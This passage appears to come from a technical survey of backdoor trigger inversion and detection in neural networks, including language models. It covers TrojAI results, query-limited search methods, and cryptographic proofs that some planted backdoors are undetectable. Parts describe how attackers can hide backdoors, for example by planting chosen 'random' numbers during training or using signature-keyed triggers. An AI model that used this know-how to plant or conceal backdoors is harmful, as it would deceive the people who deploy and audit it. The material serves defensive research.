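The black square has perfect mask overlap because the measure ignores colour. By pixel distance, an empty image is twice as close to the planted trigger as a white square in the wrong corner, because most of the image is empty. A small average difference is therefore weak evidence that a search has recovered a small trigger.

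In real results, too, recovered patterns can be about equally close to the planted trigger but differ widely in how often they cause misclassification. Sun and colleagues planted a trigger of faint stripes across whole digit images. The pattern from Isolate Trigger differed from it by an average of 0.23 per pixel and caused misclassification 99% of the time. MESA's pattern differed by 0.26 but caused misclassification only 17% of the time. They count any wrong answer as a success, so even the 99% rate doesn't show that the pattern leads to the attacker's class.

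Feature distance may seem the best measure for a defender who wants to repair the model. If $\pi$ is the planted trigger and $\pi'$ the recovered one, one version is the cosine between the average changes they cause:

$$\cos\Big(\operatorname{mean}_x\big[\varphi(\pi'(x))-\varphi(x)\big],\ \operatorname{mean}_x\big[\varphi(\pi(x))-\varphi(x)\big]\Big)$$

A value of 1 means that both patterns shift the features in the same direction on average. The value depends on the layer. Many image classifiers average their features over all positions just before the final layer, so a recovered square in the wrong corner could score close to 1 there. An adversarial perturbation could also score well, because it has to raise the same logit.

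All of these measures except ASR require the planted trigger, so researchers can use them to compare methods in an experiment but not to check a result in practice.

### Is a rough reconstruction enough?

Many researchers have treated exact reconstruction of the trigger as unnecessary. Sun and colleagues disagree, but they give two reasons for this view: methods often identify the right target class even when the recovered pattern looks nothing like the planted one, and such patterns can still be good enough for patching. They add that once the defender knows the target class, patching with randomly generated images can lower the attack success rate to below 30%, though they don't describe the experiment that produced this figure.

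The text scanner PICCOLO lists likely trigger words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It doesn't look for an exact trigger either. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored.

Sun and colleagues argue that a rough search can recover something other than the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes a face-recognition model identify Leonardo DiCaprio as Hugh Jackman. A search for a pattern that the model labels "Hugh Jackman" may produce Hugh Jackman's face instead, because the model learned his features over many rounds of training and the trigger over only a few. The problem is worse when the trigger covers the facial features or is itself something like a smile.

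Isolate Trigger tries to avoid this by pushing an image away from its own class without aiming for any other class. If a backdoor is present, the image should switch to the target class unusually quickly. The method then changes each part of the image slightly and compares the effects on the suspect model and a clean one. It searches mainly where the suspect model reacts more strongly than the clean one, but leaves out the strongest reactions because they probably come from ordinary features. It needs some clean images for the search and for training the clean model.

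Sun and colleagues say their results show that precise reconstruction leads to better repairs:

| Planted trigger | Average pixel difference | Images misclassified with the recovered pattern | Planted trigger's ASR after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two patches | 0.003 | 99% | 0.04% |
| Digits, one patch | 0.005 | 99% | 0.10% |
| Traffic signs, one patch | 0.022 | 94% | 0.13% |
| Faces, coloured square | 0.071 | 99% | 0.22% |
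| Digits, stripes | 0.229 | 99% | 2.17% |
| Traffic signs, stripes | 0.290 | 82% | 2.60% |

The ASR after patching rises with the pixel difference in every row. But the two worst results are for stripes covering the whole image, which have more pixels to get wrong and may be harder to remove for other reasons. Patching with even the least accurate pattern reduced the ASR from 100% to 2.6%, which suggests a rough reconstruction can be enough.

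A fairer test would be to repair copies of the same model using recovered patterns of varying accuracy. Sun and colleagues report repairs only with patterns from their own method. They also don't report the effect of retraining on clean images alone, although they mention earlier work in which a few rounds of such retraining disabled some backdoors.

Their detection results are a better comparison, because all the methods were tested on the same attack. On the face model with a coloured square, Isolate Trigger had a pixel difference of 0.07 and found 99% of the affected classes. Neural Cleanse recovered the trigger less accurately and found 95%, while MESA and GangSweep were the least accurate and found 50% and 56%. The methods that recovered the trigger more accurately generally found more of the affected classes, but the methods differ in so many other ways that accuracy may not be the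 reason.

The strongest argument for recovering a trigger precisely comes from models trained not to respond to near copies of it. Reese and colleagues note that some backdoors in object detectors respond only to a patch with a specific pattern, so a scanner that can't reproduce that pattern misses the backdoor. How precise the recovery must be therefore depends on how many other patterns activate the backdoor, which a defender doesn't know in advance. Repair may also require more precision than detection. Repairing a model with a single recovered patch was unreliable in Qiao and colleagues' tests.

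### What the TrojAI results measure

TrojAI is the largest test of these methods so far, but it scored detection, not the accuracy of recovered triggers. In each detection round, developers received clean and backdoored models. NIST then ran their detectors, without internet access, on withheld models, and each detector returned the probability that a model was backdoored. The rounds began with image classifiers and later included text models, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and large language models.

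Reese and colleagues list 30 results from three teams under trigger inversion, covering 17 rounds:

| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round | Range of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.61–0.93 |
| Text models | 5 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Malware and network-traffic detectors | 2 | 0.71–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
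| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best AUC was above 0.9 in 15 of the 17 rounds, but some of the perfect scores came from methods that don't recover a trigger. The detector for game-playing agents measured how sensitive their decisions were to small changes in their input. For language models, one team used BAIT, which recovers the attacker's response, and another looked for memorised text.

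A high AUC also doesn't mean a detector's probabilities are reliable. TrojAI measured this with cross-entropy, which averages $-\ln p$ over all models, where $p$ is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. Four of the 30 results were worse. One detector had an AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19, so it must have been very confident in some wrong answers.

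Most of these backdoors were also strong. In the language-model round, every planted trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The four best detectors all had a perfect AUC in the official test, but when the test team later tried them on 12 models with weaker triggers, the worst detector did little better than guessing. Weaker triggers made less difference on question-answering models, where the median AUC fell by less than 0.05.

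The detectors may also do worse outside the programme. Reese and colleagues say the detectors easily overfitted to the models supplied for a round and were very sensitive to changes in training settings. Besides noting the assumption that triggers are small and consistent, they say trigger inversion is difficult when several triggers lead to the same class or when triggers are designed to look like ordinary data.

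They also describe complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem. The repairs tested in TrojAI can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that the repaired model is clean.

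## Limits set by queries and by cryptography

Most of the searches described so far follow gradients, which a defender can calculate exactly only with the model's weights. Someone who rents a model through an online service sees only its answers. Each answer requires a query, meaning one run of the model on one input, so the number of queries limits what any search can find. Cryptography sets a different limit, which can apply even to a defender who has the weights.

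### Searching with class probabilities

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, run the Neural Cleanse search without the model's gradients. Their method, B3D, replaces the single mask with a list $q$, which gives each pixel's probability of being in the mask. In each step, B3D draws 50 random masks $m_j$ from these probabilities, applies each to a batch of images, and uses the model's class probabilities to calculate the Neural Cleanse loss $F(m_j)$. The estimated gradient for the parameters that set $q$ is

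$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} F(m_j)\cdot 2\,(m_j-q)$$

If masks that include a certain pixel tend to have a higher loss than masks without it, that pixel's entry is positive, and the next step makes the pixel less likely to be included. B3D adjusts the colours similarly, using 50 random variations of the pattern. Each step therefore takes 100 queries for every image in the batch. At the end, the defender compares mask sizes across classes, as in Neural Cleanse.

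The defender can use clean images or make synthetic ones, adjusting random images through further queries until the model assigns some to every class. With either kind, Dong and colleagues correctly classified 97.5% of their CIFAR-10 models, compared with 95% for Neural Cleanse. The synthetic version needs neither data nor the model's weights, while DeepInspect needs the weights even though it is labeled black-box.

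### Searching with labels alone

AEVA, by Guo and colleagues, needs only the predicted label. Small changes to an image usually don't change its label, so AEVA first blends the image with one from the suspected target class until the label is about to switch. Tiny random changes can then change the label. AEVA tries 200 of them and averages them, counting each as positive if it leads to the suspected class and negative otherwise. The average points roughly along the gradient.

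AEVA uses these estimates to find a small change to each image that makes the model predict the suspected class. For a backdoor's target class, the change tends to be concentrated on the trigger's pixels, so its largest value is unusually high. One image is not enough to detect this, because in a test on CIFAR-10, 47% of the largest values for the target class were within the range for clean classes. If the values are independent across images, the chance that all six from six images fall in that range is 0.47<sup>6</sup>, about 1%.

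The defender needs 40 clean images per class to run AEVA. Depending on the dataset and attack, AEVA found the target class in 87% to 100% of backdoored models without flagging another class. It failed on triggers of about 14×14 pixels or larger in a 64×64 image. AEVA calculates a separate change for each image, so it doesn't return a single trigger that works on many images.

### Searching a set of templates

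*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a template for a possible trigger, such as a patch, a faint pattern over the whole image, or a warp. The template determines what the search can vary. For a patch, this is its position, shape, size and colours.

The search begins with a random trigger, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it also keeps many changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre trigger that no small change can improve. This procedure is known as simulated annealing. The score is a smoothed ASR over $b$ clean images:

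$$\frac1b\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}$$

Here $\delta(x)$ is the target class's probability on the stamped image minus the highest probability of any other class. The score can therefore improve even when no label changes.

Popovic and colleagues flag a model when the score exceeds 95%, and report that $\lambda = 0.6$ works best. But the formula can't exceed 65% at that setting if probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their code presumably scales the values differently.

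The method needs 32 clean images and, for each class, 10,000 steps. That is at least 320,000 queries per class. Running them takes about a minute on the defender's own hardware but could be expensive through a paid service.

DeBackdoor perfectly separated clean models from models with WaNet warps on three datasets, while AEVA did little better than guessing. But DeBackdoor's warp template uses WaNet's formula and original grid sizes, so the defender started with a good description of the trigger. Popovic and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss an attack that fits none of the templates. DeBackdoor also did worse on handwritten digits with patches of up to 10×10 pixels, which are large enough to redraw the digit and so work on clean models too.

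### The query budget

These results show how many queries particular methods use, but another method might need far fewer. Hwang and Seok ask how many queries the best possible method would need for functional recovery, which means returning any trigger whose ASR reaches a threshold $\tau$.

They suppose that the suspect model is one of $H$ possible models, which they call victims. The defender knows the whole list but not which victim they have. A query applies a candidate trigger to an image and returns the predicted label. A procedure's query budget is the smallest number $q$ such that, for every victim $h$,

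$$\Pr_h\big[\text{it returns a working trigger within } q \text{ queries}\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. The optimal budget is the lowest that any procedure can achieve. Computation between queries is free, and the defender may return a trigger without having tested it.

As a baseline, they consider drawing candidates at random and testing each on $r$ fresh images. Let $\rho$ be the share of candidates that work, and suppose that every candidate's ASR differs from the threshold by at least a margin $\eta$. It is then enough to test $L$ candidates, where

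$$L=\left\lceil\frac1\rho\ln\frac2\delta\right\rceil,\qquad r=\left\lceil\frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{4L}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

Suppose that 0.1% of candidates work, the margin is 0.1, and the defender accepts a 5% chance of failure. The number of candidates, $L$, is then 1,000 × ln 40, which rounds up to 3,689 and leaves about a 2.5% chance that none of them works. The number of images per candidate is 50 × ln 295,120, which rounds up to 630 and keeps the chance of misjudging any candidate below another 2.5%. The defender therefore makes a total of 3,689 × 630 = 2,324,070 queries.

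The margin is a strong assumption. With a threshold of 80% and a margin of 0.1, every candidate must have an ASR of at least 90% or at most 70%. Real triggers can fall in between. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would require 100 times as many images per candidate.

However, the defender could save many queries by dropping a candidate after a run of failures. The rarity of working triggers is harder to overcome. If only one 3×3 patch in 134 million works, as in the earlier half-range example, the formulas give about 600 billion queries.

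A search that learns from earlier answers can do much better. Hwang and Seok tested one on CIFAR-10 models with an ordinary patch trigger. The defender knew that the trigger consisted of white pixels within a certain 8×8 region, which allows 2<sup>64</sup> patterns. With 32,768 queries, enough to test 341 patterns, the search found a trigger with an ASR of at least 90% in 87% of trials when it learned only whether each answer was the target class, and in 89% when it saw the full label. They had also used these models to develop the search, so the rates may be too high. Attackers can train backdoors to resist inversion, and the same search succeeded far less often on those.

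### Same success rates, different difficulty

Hwang and Seok prove that the optimal query budget cannot, in general, be predicted from each candidate's ASR and how often each query returns each label. They construct two families of victims, FAST and SLOW, that match on both measures but need very different numbers of queries.

In the version with 24 victims and 24 candidate triggers, each candidate works on exactly one victim. Sixteen victims are numbered 0 to 15, and each has its own trigger. The other eight candidates work only on eight auxiliary victims, but the defender can use them as probes on the numbered victims. When a probe fails on a numbered victim, the model returns label 1 or label 2.

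In FAST, this label reveals one binary digit of the victim's number, which halves the number of possible victims. Four probes reveal all four digits and narrow 16 possible victims to one, and the defender returns the matching trigger.

In SLOW, probe $i$ returns label 1 for victim $i$ and label 2 for the other seven victims numbered 0 to 7. For victims 8 to 15 the labels are reversed, so the probe returns label 2 for victim $8+i$ and label 1 for the other seven. Each label still comes from eight of the 16 victims, as in FAST. But after the first answer, the second query may rule out only two of the remaining eight victims, and each later query only one. The number of possible victims then falls from 16 to 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and finally 1, which takes seven queries.

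No strategy can guarantee fewer queries, because any query can return an answer that rules out at most one of victims 0 to 7. The auxiliary victims are quicker to identify in both families.

If the defender learns only whether the answer is the target class, both families need 23 queries. Each query then tests a single victim, and the last one needs no test. In general, the budgets are $\log_2(2H/3)$ for FAST, $H/3-1$ for SLOW from 12 victims upwards, and $H-1$ with yes-or-no answers:

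| Possible victims | FAST | SLOW | Yes-or-no answers, either family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 3,145,728 | 21 | 1,048,575 | 3,145,727 |

Even if the defender accepts a 50% chance of failure, the largest family in the table still needs at least 524,287 queries in SLOW, while 21 are always enough in FAST. The gap also remains in a variant where two triggers work on each victim, so the defender doesn't have to identify the victim exactly. The budgets for 24 victims are then 3, 4 and 11, and the difference between FAST and SLOW again grows with the number of victims.

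Hwang and Seok point out that every query starts with the same mutual information in both families. Mutual information here measures how much can be learned about the victim from an answer, not how varied a generator's patches are. With 24 victims, the first probe provides 1.42 nats in both families. If the victim is a numbered one, a second probe provides another 0.69 nats in FAST but only 0.56 in SLOW, where its answer partly repeats the first. Two searches that start with equal mutual information are therefore not necessarily equally hard.

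To check that real networks can behave this way, they trained a FAST and a SLOW classifier on CIFAR-10 for every victim in the families of 12, 24 and 48. The candidates were black-and-white 4×4 patches in the bottom right corner. All 6,048 answers on a fixed test image matched the construction. For each classifier, only the intended candidate had an ASR of at least 90% on other images. The theoretical budgets therefore apply exactly to these networks when the defender makes every query on that fixed test image.

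The construction is highly artificial. The attacker has to train the model to give a specific wrong answer to each failed candidate, and the defender has to know in advance how each possible victim would respond. With only 24 candidates, a real defender could try them all. The result rules out a general formula based on success rates and label frequencies, but it doesn't predict how many queries an ordinary backdoored model would take.

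### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Hwang and Seok limit the number of queries but allow unlimited computation, whereas cryptographic results allow many queries but apply only to efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved two kinds of result. The first applies to any classifier, but only against defenders limited to queries. It assumes secure digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. An attacker can add a backdoor that is activated by a small change to the input, which only someone with the key can make. Even with query access to both the original and the backdoored model, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which they differ, except with negligible probability.

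For trigger inversion, this means that any pattern found through queries would have the same effect on the original model. A search could still return an adversarial perturbation with a high attack success rate, but it would not come from the backdoor. Seeing the attacker's altered inputs doesn't help either, because the defender still can't create a new one.

The second result covers defenders who have the weights, the architecture and the training data. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $D$ any efficient test that outputs 1 for "backdoored". The theorem states that

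$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|$$

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the underlying cryptographic problem gets larger. The test $D$ could be a complete run of Neural Cleanse, from the search for each class to the anomaly index. It would flag clean and backdoored models almost equally often. Better optimisers, more images or a larger generator would not change this as long as the whole procedure remains efficient.

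This stronger guarantee applies only to certain simple models. One is Random Fourier Features, which turns the input into random features and learns from those. The attacker follows the training procedure but replaces its random numbers with chosen ones that look random. Telling the chosen numbers from truly random ones would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for random networks with one hidden layer, assuming it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random graph.

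*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* concludes that even full access to a model may not enable reliable detection. This has been proved for these simple models, but not for the deep networks used in most trigger inversion experiments. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that attackers who only poison the training data would probably fail to make their backdoors undetectable, because existing tests can find traces of the poisoning.

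### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor they can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, choose a random number $u$ and use the program to calculate

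$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

The random number cancels out, so the answer should still be $x+y$, but the program receives different inputs each time. The calculation takes three calls, and all three are right together more than half the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work on backdoored models when the model is accurate on average and the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. The methods need only query access to the model, and the guarantee holds even if the backdoor is undetectable.

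The new methods query the model on random inputs drawn from the normal data distribution, where most of its answers are correct. This is more reliable than adding noise to a suspicious input and averaging the answers, because an attacker can also corrupt every input near the suspicious one.

This approach works only if the defender knows how the true answers to different inputs are related. That relationship is known for addition, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether a photograph shows an airplane. The approach also corrects the model's predictions without recovering the trigger.

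### What poisoned labels can hide

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training data can't use cryptography to hide what activates it from a defender who has the model's weights. The result concerns reconstructing the trigger, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. The argument treats the trigger as a rule that decides which inputs activate the backdoor. If ordinary training can teach the model this rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples could run the same procedure and learn to recognise triggers about as accurately as the model does. The attacker can't use labels to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn.

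Kaneko tested this on four language models with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single number in a secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers in a way related to a cryptographic problem. On new inputs, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

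This argument doesn't apply to the undetectable backdoors from 2022 because the attacker changes the model directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. A defender who downloads a finished model usually can't tell whether an attacker had that much control.

The argument also assumes that the defender has representative, correctly labelled examples of inputs with and without the trigger, which someone trying to reconstruct an unknown trigger usually lacks. Kaneko therefore also used the text scanner PICCOLO to propose likely triggers, and checked which ones made the backdoored model give the attacker's response. The backdoor required up to ten strings to appear together. With one or two strings, examples obtained this way were as useful as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs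 failed even with 10,000.
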